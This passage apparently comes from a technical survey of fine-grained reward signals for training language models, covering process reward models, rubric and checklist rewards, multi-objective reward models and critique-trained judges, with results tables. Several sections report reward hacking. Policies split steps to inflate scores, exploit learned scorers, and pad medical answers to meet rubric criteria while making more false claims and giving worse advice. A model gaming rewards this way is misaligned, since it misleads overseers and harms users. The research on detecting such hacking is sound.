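Researchers soon looked for ways to replace human labelers. Math-Shepherd, the most widely copied method, has a model finish the solution several times from each step and labels the step by how often the final answer is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that this Monte Carlo estimate needs no human labels for individual steps but still depends on the final answer.

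In the boiling answer, for example, the first sentence already gives the right answer, so nearly every continuation would end correctly, and the method would label the false second sentence as good. The method measures the value of a position, as PPO's critic does, so a wrong step can have a high value if the model recovers from it.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba, compares three sources of labels. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and tested how well the models found the first error in a solution (on the ProcessBench benchmark) and chose the best of eight solutions.

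| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best of eight, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

F1 here combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't. Training on human labels gave the best results for locating errors despite the smallest dataset, but those labels covered different solutions, so only the first two rows can be compared directly. The order reversed on the best-of-eight test, where none of the three beat a simple majority vote (66.2%).

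Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the second test checking only final answers. Policies often reach a right answer by a wrong route, so a reward model that overlooks bad steps can still do well on this test. In several published process models, the lowest score fell on the last step in over 40% of solutions, so those models had in effect become outcome models. This also weakens the case that Lightman and colleagues made with best-of-500, since a reward model can do well there without judging steps well. Zhang and colleagues got better training data by keeping only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the language model agreed on the error's location. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger set filtered this way reached an F1 of 73.5.

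By 2026 the best results no longer required step labels for training. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) have a language model check a solution in writing, label each step and then predict whether the final answer is right. GRPO rewards only that prediction. With 3,200 solutions, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, above GPT-5.4-Instruct at 79.4.

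It is odd that a single bit about the outcome should teach a model to find errors, given how poorly such bits assign credit elsewhere. Fan and colleagues offer an explanation based on information theory. Let $Z$ be the checker's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the checker can tell before it reasons. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

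The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome at first glance. The second is the uncertainty corresponding to the checker's error rate $P_e$. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once all the step labels are known. If these are 1 bit, 0.47 bits (an error rate of 10%) and 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. This guarantee is weak, and it doesn't ensure that the labels the checker prints are right. But it implies that the method should struggle when the step labels leave the outcome uncertain, as in agent tasks, where one bad action may not decide the outcome. On those tasks, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

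Much of the method's performance appears to come from the written reasoning. Fan and colleagues also trained an implicit process reward model, which derives step scores from outcome labels much as DPO implies token rewards. With the same 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and number of solutions, the implicit model scored 26.7 and their method scored 77.7.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use neither step labels nor final answers in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability a language model assigns to that sign. If the model gives 0.9 to a plus after sentence 1 of the boiling answer and 0.8 to a minus after sentence 2, then "the first error is in sentence 2" scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Judging many solutions together makes these scores more reliable. They then train a reward model to predict the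 error positions that score best.

People have become less important as labelers of mathematical steps, although their labels still define the benchmarks. This doesn't necessarily apply to feedback in general. Fan and colleagues' method needs outcomes that a computer can check, and Gadetsky and colleagues' method needs a language model that can already recognize the errors. Neither method could reveal that a particular reader found a remark distracting.

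### When policies train on step scores

Step scores are easy to exploit because a policy trained on them can change how it divides its work into steps. Suppose the reward is the share of steps that are correct. A four-step solution with one wrong step gets 0.75. If the policy splits each of the three correct steps into three smaller ones, nine of the ten steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.90, even though the mistake remains.

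*ScalePRM* (2025) observed this kind of inflation when the average step score made up 40% of the reward. Under another reward rule, which had no penalty on the number of steps, policies instead collapsed to single-step solutions. Multiplying the step scores would also favor fewer steps, since one step at 0.98 scores higher than ten steps at 0.98 each. Outcome scores were also unreliable as rewards. In the same study, a policy trained on an outcome reward model improved steadily for 400 updates and then suddenly collapsed, while policies trained on the process models' overall verdicts reached a perfect reward within 50 to 100 updates.

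*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the general condition for avoiding this. At every point, the actions with the highest total of future step rewards must also lead to the best expected outcome. Potential-based shaping meets the condition, but scoring each step on its own merits may not.

Gadetsky and colleagues found that policies quickly learned to exploit even a process model trained on correct step labels. Policies exploited the team's unsupervised model less often and less severely. Using that model as the reward improved a small mathematics model's accuracy by 4% over training on checked final answers. *VeriGate* (2026) argues against relying on process models as the main reward, because they learn from imperfect labels and policies find their systematic mistakes. For agents that operate apps on a screen, *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) rewards milestones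 that can be verified objectively, which leaves the agent less to exploit than learned scores for every click would.

Human span labels carry the same risk. For example, Fine-Grained RLHF gives a reward for each sub-sentence, so a policy could get more reward by adding commas. Wu and colleagues don't report this behavior, but their training was short, and a stronger policy trained for longer would be a better test.

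### Marks on an image

The same idea works outside text. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had people judge 18,000 generated images. Annotators clicked on places that looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and on places that didn't match the prompt. They also clicked on the prompt words that the image misrepresented, and rated each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, beauty and overall quality.

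Three people judged each image. Each click was turned into a small disk, and the three sets of disks were averaged into a heatmap. A heatmap can preserve disagreement over boundaries, which Wu and colleagues had handled by rounding marks up to whole sentences. Places that all three people marked appear brighter than places that only one person marked.

Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict all of this feedback for new images. Its plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with people's, but it found only about a third of the misrepresented words.

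To repair an image, they turned the predicted heatmap into a mask and had Muse, an image generator, repaint only the masked regions. To improve Muse itself, they generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts and fine-tuned it on the best image for each prompt, if that image's predicted plausibility score was high enough. People judged the fine-tuned model's images more plausible in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%.

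The improvement in the generator therefore came from one scalar per image. The heatmaps guided repairs but were not used to train the generator, and Liang and colleagues leave their use as a reward for reinforcement learning to future work. The study shows that people can mark regions and that a model can learn to predict them, but it does not show that training on regions produces a better generator than training on ratings.

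### Where, but not how

A label on a sentence or step can show where and how the policy went wrong, but it has to be converted into a number before it can affect training, and it doesn't specify what the policy should have written. Text2Grad starts with written critiques, but it also converts them into numerical scores for spans.

How much this matters depends on the probability the policy already gives the correct word, "falls". Suppose the mark on sentence 2 gives "rises" an advantage of −1. The update pushes up the logit of every other word in proportion to that word's current probability. If "falls" has a probability of 70%, its logit gets a push of +0.70, and the policy soon switches to it. If "falls" has a probability of only 1%, the push is +0.01. The policy could also learn from writing "falls" by chance, but only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts would include it.

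Precise labels therefore help least with the errors that the policy is most confident about. For these errors, a person could supply the right word instead. Wu and colleagues' workers supplied such corrections for the answers they marked, but the researchers used these corrections in training only to rank answers by completeness.

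## Separate scores for separate qualities

A rater could give the boiling answer 2 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 out of 5 for clarity instead of one overall score. The feedback is then a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per quality. It shows what kind of fault the answer has, but not where the fault is. The entries can be ratings of fixed attributes, yes-or-no answers to stated principles, or verdicts on a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one particular prompt. Most training methods then add up the entries, much as Fine-Grained RLHF does with its three reward models.

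### The weighted sum

If a response has scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and quality $k$ has weight $w_k$, the usual reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k r_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Suppose three answers to the same question get these scores between 0 and 1:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Equal weights | 70% on accuracy | 30% on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
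| Short | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The thorough and short answers tie under equal weights and get different scores under the other two weightings. The balanced answer never wins, because under any weighting the better of the other two answers scores at least 0.60. A person who needs an answer to be passable on both qualities might still choose the balanced one, and no weighted sum of these scores can represent that preference.

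Weighting the rewards also gives developers less control than it seems to. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length barely changed how many answers to competition problems ran over the limit. The length reward was so much easier to earn that the models still learned to optimize for it.

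### Attribute ratings alongside comparisons

A multi-objective reward model outputs one score per attribute, and training fits these scores to people's ratings. HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 20,000 rated responses, covers attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Such ratings are much scarcer than comparisons between responses, so models trained on them alone tend to judge overall quality poorly.

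Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both kinds of data at once. One language model turns each response into a list of features. From these features, one output layer computes an overall score $r_s$ and another computes a vector of attribute scores $\mathbf{r}_m$. With $\mathbf{a}$ for the human ratings, training adds the squared error of the attribute scores to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

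$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r_s) + \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \mathbf{r}_m(x, y) - \mathbf{a} \big\rVert^2$$

They argue that training on ratings and comparisons together improves both the attribute scores and the overall score. The ratings force the shared features to distinguish correctness from verbosity, so the overall score relies less on shortcuts. The comparisons are plentiful and train the features to reflect which responses are better overall, which improves the attribute scores.

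Joint training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's averaged attribute scores on RewardBench from 66.0% to 79.9%. It raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model's overall score from 64.2% to 71.0%. A separate, larger reward model also graded policies trained with PPO. Its grades kept rising when the policy was trained on the joint model's overall score, but when the policy was trained on an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward, they rose and then fell while the training reward kept climbing.

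However, the joint models trained on both datasets while each baseline trained on only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if ratings and comparisons broadly agree, the average attribute score is at least $c\,r_s - \varepsilon$, where $r_s$ is the overall score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. This guarantee is weak because a higher overall score raises only the lower bound, and the attribute scores can still fall.

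### From written feedback to yes-or-no principles

Fixed attributes limit people to qualities that someone chose in advance. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the qualities from written comments in HelpSteer3-Feedback, a dataset of 40,821 prompts with two responses each. Up to three people commented on each response, writing 50 to 250 words each. The method, Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback, has four steps.

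1. **Extract principles.** A language model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the qualities that each comment mentions. It marks each one as fulfilled, not fulfilled or partially fulfilled, and quotes the supporting words. For example, a remark that a code fix needs a comment on line 5 becomes "includes inline comments: no".
2. **Remove doubtful ones.** Software drops a principle if the quoted words don't closely match the comment. The researchers also remove partially fulfilled principles and the catch-all "helpfulness".
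3. **Require agreement.** A principle stays only if every other annotator of that response mentioned something similar. An embedding model, which measures similarity of meaning, matches "accuracy" with "correctness". This step does most of the work of reducing 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that mean the same.
4. **Train the reward model.** Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and learns to predict "Yes" or "No". The reward is

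$$R = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

so a 90% chance of "Yes" and a 10% chance of "No" give $\ln 9$, about 2.2.

Three volunteers checked 126 extracted principles, and their majority verdict matched 88.9% of them. The filters that produce this reliability also discard over 90% of the principles. If only one of three people noticed the mistake about air pressure and the other two never mentioned accuracy, that observation would be lost. The location is lost too, since "includes inline comments: no" doesn't identify line 5.

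Wang and colleagues compared their reward models with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. They also trained a generative version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and compared it with an earlier generative model trained on similar data. The benchmarks RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a reward model recognizes correct answers. PrincipleBench, which the researchers built from human labels, covers seven qualities, including clarity and lack of repetition.

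| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| RLBFF, answers at once | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Earlier generative model | 82.7 | 75.1 | 82.1 |
| RLBFF, generative | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Part of the advantage comes from telling the model what to look for. The researchers gave it a suitable principle for each category of test question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category instead, the score of the version that answers at once fell to 70.9 on JudgeBench, which removed almost three quarters of its lead over Bradley-Terry. On RM-Bench it fell only to 81.9. Both generative models did worse on PrincipleBench than the models that answer at once, perhaps because reasoning models learn to focus on correctness.

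The researchers then used the generative reward model to train Qwen3-32B, whose score on Arena Hard v2, a chat benchmark, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry model. Only the generative reward model could reason, so the principles may not explain the whole difference. Each training example used a single principle, so the researchers didn't have to choose weights for several scores, but the response's other qualities went unscored.

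### Rubrics and checklists

"Accuracy" doesn't specify what an accurate answer to a particular question should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. For a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs, recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours is an essential criterion, while interpreting the patient's base deficit is optional. A second model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Another version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, worked better overall.

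The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on other HealthBench prompts. The policy scored 23.9% when trained on a judge's plain ratings and 32.0% when the judge used a rubric written without a reference answer. With a reference answer available, the scores were 31.7% for plain ratings and 35.9% for rubrics. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. Removing the labels for each criterion's importance didn't lower the score, so the benefit came from the criteria rather than their weighting.

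In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a model reads responses of varying quality to an instruction and lists the ways they could fail as yes-or-no questions, each with an importance weight. Another model grades each item, helped by a program when code can check it, for example by counting commas. The weighted average of the grades determines which of two responses DPO should prefer, so the separate grades are still reduced to a single preference.

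On InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements a response meets, training with checklists raised the policy's score from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the score to 76.1%. Training with ArmoRM, an existing attribute-based reward model, raised it to 83.5% but made the policy worse on another instruction-following test. Only checklists improved results on all five benchmarks in the study.

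### How policies exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. It measures judging mistakes by how often three stronger models all disagreed when the training judge newly marked a criterion as met. During training on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge. A typical mistake was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both training and evaluation, so their gains on HealthBench may be somewhat inflated.

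A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. After training with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the new policy on 85.8% of medical prompts, but the same models preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they graded without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and under 9% depended on checking facts or avoiding faults. The new policy wrote longer answers with more false claims.

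According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), adding the criteria into one score is also part of the problem, because a model can make up for missing the crucial criterion by meeting several easy ones. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the advice suited the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

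The proposed remedy puts related criteria into groups $I_k$ and gives credit only if a response meets every criterion in the group:

$$\tilde s_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Meeting two of three equally weighted criteria earns 0.67 under a sum but nothing as a group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. With these changes, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8 and the HealthBench score reached 35.0. The advice was still much less suitable than before training.

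Other defences change the judge or the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found policies whose answers claimed to satisfy a rubric but lacked the requested derivation, and regraded those answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed rules for criteria that software can verify and a model to judge the rest. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.

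### Keeping the scores apart during training

Even a perfect rubric loses most of its detail if training reduces it to one advantage for all tokens. Suppose the boiling answer fails the criterion for explaining the cause but meets the one for giving a temperature. If the criteria have equal weight and half the rollouts meet each, their contributions to the advantage are −0.25 and +0.25. These cancel, so GRPO doesn't discourage the false sentence or encourage the useful one.

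One alternative to fixed weights is a constraint, such as making answers as short as possible while keeping average accuracy above a threshold $\tau$. Training then uses the reward

$$r_{\text{brevity}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{accuracy}} - \tau)$$

and raises $\lambda$ whenever accuracy is too low. This adjusts the weight automatically, but each response still gets a single number, and Zhang and colleagues note that such training is often unstable. A stricter option is to award one quality only when another is present. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers increased from 0.2% to 12.3%.

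That run also used GDPO, their variant of GRPO, which computes a normalized advantage for each reward and then adds them. Suppose one of two rollouts passes two checks and the other passes neither. GRPO with standard-deviation scaling gives them advantages of ±0.71, the same as if they differed on only one check, whereas GDPO gives ±1.41. Using GDPO instead of GRPO raised a small model's accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 30.2% to 32.8%.

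But GDPO doesn't always prevent cancellation. If two rollouts pass only the first check and a third passes only the second, every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also add up to zero, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case that GDPO handles. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also objects that GDPO still weights goals implicitly, so conflicting goals interfere with each other.

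In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train on one kind of criterion at a time, such as completeness and then accuracy, instead of adding the different kinds together. On HealthBench, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.690 to 0.716 and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 0.762 to 0.788. They point out that averaging the kinds makes rollouts' rewards more alike, with a variance of 0.10 compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate kinds. This difference in variance can't fully explain the improvement, because their version of GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which largely removes the difference.

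All these methods still give every token in a response the same advantage. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, keep a separate advantage for each criterion and direct it to the relevant tokens. They add the criterion to the policy's prompt and measure how much the next-token probabilities change at each position $t$. From this change $d_t$, each of the $T$ tokens gets a weight

$$\omega_t = T\,\frac{e^{\beta d_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{\beta d_u}}$$

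where $\beta$ controls how concentrated the weights are. They average 1, so they move credit around without changing its total or its sign. Suppose each criterion gives a weight of 3 to the tokens of its own sentence and ⅓ to all others:

| Advantage per token | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 (false) | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause | −0.08 | −0.75 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Gives a temperature | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.75 | +0.08 |
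| CoCA's total | 0 | −0.67 | +0.67 | 0 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conflicts like this occurred in about half of the rollouts, where at least one criterion's advantage had the opposite sign to the total. Across seven medical and scientific benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.3% before training, 60.3% with ordinary rubric rewards and 64.5% with CoCA. Scores also rose on multiple-choice tests, where a lenient judge matters less. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the average fell to 53.1%, below the untrained model. *DRACO* (2026) applies a coarser version of the idea to agents, using rubric grades to give each step its own advantage.

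CoCA uses the policy's own predictions to find the relevant tokens, because the judge's verdict doesn't show where the fault is. If the policy hasn't learned how air pressure changes with altitude, its prediction of "rises" may change little even with the criterion in its prompt. A written criticism of that sentence would supply the missing fact.

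## Reward models trained on written critiques

A written critique such as "air pressure falls with altitude" corrects one answer, but a reward model trained on it can also learn what to look for in other answers. How much the policy improves then depends on whether the reward model scores each response as a whole or scores its parts separately.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A *generative reward model* writes an assessment of two responses before it names the better one. If $c$ is its critique and $l$ its verdict, the probability of writing both is

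$$P(c, l \mid x, y_A, y_B) = P(c \mid x, y_A, y_B)\; P(l \mid x, y_A, y_B, c)$$

Developers usually train such a judge with GRPO and reward it only when its verdict matches people's preference. A judge that guesses is right half the time, and every lucky guess reinforces the reasons that came before it. If people reject the boiling answer because of its mistake about air pressure, a judge that writes "the other answer is better organized" gets the same reward as one that finds the mistake. *R-Align* (2026) calls this spurious correctness.

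In their paper on reward modeling from natural language human feedback (RM-NLHF), Wang and colleagues measured how often models reach the right verdict but give a flawed critique. Among right verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts. They counted a critique as flawed if it had little in common with a person's critique of the same pair of responses, so valid reasons that the person left out inflate these figures. Right verdicts with flawed critiques were rare on mathematics problems, because invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

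*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons 19 models gave for preferring one response to another with the reasons people gave. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People gave four reasons for their choice, including that the losing response omitted the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response. o3, the larger model, gave three of the four reasons, while o3-mini gave none and instead praised the winning response's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters". Across the whole test, even the best models matched only about 40% of people's reasons.

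Such a judge can do well on a benchmark and still reward a policy for the wrong behavior. If the judge gives higher scores to responses with a heading that promises brevity, the policy can learn to write the heading and still exceed the length limit.

Rewarding only verdicts did teach Fan and colleagues' checker to find mathematical errors, but many different reasons can support the same preference.

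### Rewarding the judge's reasons

RM-NLHF pays the judge a bonus for giving the same reasons as a person. A language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the key arguments from both critiques, meaning those strong enough to decide the comparison alone. It then counts the matches. Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that match the person's, recall is the share of the person's arguments that the judge found, and $S$ is their F1 score, which is high only if both are. The reward is

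$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } S \le 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } S > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus, at most 1. Suppose the person's only argument is that the boiling answer gets air pressure backwards, and the judge picks the right answer each time:

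| Judge's reasons | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Air pressure, organization | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Air pressure and three others | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

The last row shows why recall alone would be a poor measure. When Wang and colleagues trained the judge on recall alone, it learned to list as many criticisms as possible. When they used F1, the judge learned to repeat the same criticism as training went on, so they told the scoring model to give repetition a zero.

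The bonus also helps when every verdict in a group of rollouts is right, because training on verdicts alone would give every rollout an advantage of zero. If two of eight rollouts earn a bonus of 1, those two get an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25, so the judge can still learn which reasons were better.

A person's critique contains information that an automatic judge may lack. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5 mini was right only 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound. When it compared the critique with a person's key arguments, its accuracy rose to 86%. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. Better models may therefore depend less on the human text, though 49 examples are too few to be sure.

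Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs came with human critiques. For the rest, a second reward model called MetaRM predicts the reward, including the bonus, from the judge's critique. MetaRM learns from the pairs with human critiques and is updated throughout training, because the judge's writing changes and a fixed MetaRM became steadily less accurate. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

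The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks of human preferences and correct answers:

| Judge | Training signal | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Verdicts | 57.6% | 70.4% |
| RRM | Verdicts | 59.0% | 70.1% |
| RM-NLHF without the bonus | Verdicts | 61.6% | not reported |
| RM-NLHF | Verdicts and reasons | 63.4% | 73.0% |

The third row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same data and settings as RM-NLHF. The paper gives RM-NLHF's 7B average as 64.8%, but the model's seven scores average 63.4%, so the critiques added 1.9 points, not 3.2. An ordinary 8B scalar reward model scored higher than both of these models, at 68.7%. However, generative judges gained more from size, and the 32B RM-NLHF beat a 70B scalar model (71.8%).

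The effect on a policy was larger. After 100 steps of GRPO, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only judge and lost 39%, averaged over four language models as evaluators. Its answers were also shorter. But the policy never received the critiques. The judge only compares pairs, so the researchers ran a tournament among the rollouts and converted the results into one score per rollout.

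### Better ways to check the reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a judge gets no reward unless at least one of its reasons matches one that people gave. The method multiplies the verdict reward, 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons, which is higher when the matching reasons come earlier in the judge's list. If people gave two reasons and the judge's first and third match them, the score is $(1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. If its second and third match, it is $(1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58$. Compared with training on the verdict alone, this method raised accuracy by 7 points on JudgeBench and 3 on RM-Bench.

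Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, object that RM-NLHF squeezes a whole critique into one number, just as preference labels do. They train a model on human critiques to write a list of points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A verifier then labels each point as matched, missing or misstated. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the three counts, the reasons earn

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

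so a misstated point costs more than a missing one. The labels have a further use when every verdict in a group is wrong. The judge sees which points one of its critiques missed, but not the right verdict, and tries again. If the new verdict is right, that attempt replaces the old one and GRPO has something to learn from. EnGRICH beat RM-NLHF on a mixture of 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques.

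All three methods treat a person's reasons as the standard. *Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that agreement with a reference explanation doesn't show that a reason supports the verdict. If the person objected only to the remark about pasta, a judge that found the mistake about air pressure would earn no bonus under RM-NLHF. Withholding the bonus would be right if the goal is to predict that person's taste, but wrong if the goal is to find the answer's worst fault.

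### From a critique to token rewards

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns each critique into rewards for parts of the response, a step that these judges leave out. Although its name refers to gradients, the method does not differentiate through the text of the critique.

1. **Annotate.** GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique and quotes the phrases that the critique praises or faults.
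2. **Train the judge.** An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to write the critique and the list of phrases for new responses.
3. **Score the tokens.** Every token in a praised phrase gets +1, every token in a faulted phrase −1 and every other token 0.
4. **Train the policy.** PPO uses these rewards together with the usual penalty for drift.

Suppose the judge writes that sentence 2 of the boiling answer is backwards because air pressure falls with altitude, and that the temperatures in sentence 3 are helpful. It faults the phrase "air pressure rises with altitude" and praises all of sentence 3. At one token per word, the faulted phrase gets −5 and the 20 tokens of sentence 3 get +20, so the answer totals +15 despite its mistake. "Rises" gets the same −1 as "air", though only "rises" is wrong. The critique includes the correct word, "falls", but the rewards don't, so the policy still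 has to discover it.

PPO also credits each token with the rewards that come after it, so local rewards don't produce local credit without good value estimates. Suppose the value network predicts zero everywhere and a reward's weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each further token. The three faulted tokens from "rises" onwards then contribute −2.85 to the advantage of "rises", and the praise for sentence 3 contributes +10.45. The total is +7.60, so the false word would become more likely. A value network that predicted the praise for sentence 3 would cancel it and leave −2.85.

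### Results of Text2Grad

| Task and measure | PPO, scalar reward | Text2Grad, no critique first | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: ROUGE-L, overlap with a human summary | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code: problems solved at the first attempt | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| Questions: AlpacaEval 2.0 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

For the middle column, GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning and writing a critique. This did worse than ordinary PPO on code and questions, so writing the critique seems to matter mainly because it leads to better marks.

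These comparisons don't show how much the placement of rewards within a response matters. Text2Grad's reward model learned from GPT-4o's critiques, while the scalar reward models learned from preference pairs, so they differed in training information as well as output. A fairer control would add up Text2Grad's token rewards and give the total as a single reward at the end of the response.

The main experiments used no human critiques, but an appendix reports one run with them. On summaries, human feedback gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, close to GPT-4o's 0.291 and above PPO's 0.262. This is encouraging, although it covers one task with short texts. The same appendix also reports tests of finer rewards. Giving nouns and verbs full weight and other words a fifth of it, which would put more of the penalty on "rises", lowered the score to 0.237. Labeling about 70% of all tokens lowered it to 0.196,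 about the level before reinforcement learning.

The judge often fails to find the faults. The researchers compared its marks with GPT-4o's:

| Dataset | Precision on faulted tokens | Recall on faulted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KodCode (code) | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| SLF5K (summaries) | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| UltraFeedback (questions) | 0.46 | 0.22 |

On UltraFeedback, the judge missed 78% of the tokens that GPT-4o faulted, and GPT-4o had faulted only 46% of the tokens the judge penalized. Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because a missed fault receives a reward of zero while a false mark pushes the policy the wrong way. But 46% precision is also low. People who checked 100 examples accepted 82% of the annotations on this dataset, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about which of several reasonable phrases to mark. Even so, a mistake like the one in sentence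 2 would often go unpenalized. The method looks strongest for code, where faults are easiest to define.

### Do local rewards count three times as much?

The paper also argues that token rewards are nearly three times as effective as a final reward for assigning credit early in a response. Let $\gamma$ discount later rewards, and let $\lambda$ now be the setting of generalized advantage estimation that controls how far PPO looks ahead. With the value network held constant, a reward at token $k$ reaches an earlier token $t$ with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}$. The same reward paid at the last token $T$ has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}$. The ratio is

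$$\frac{(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}}{(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}} = (\gamma\lambda)^{-(T-k)}$$

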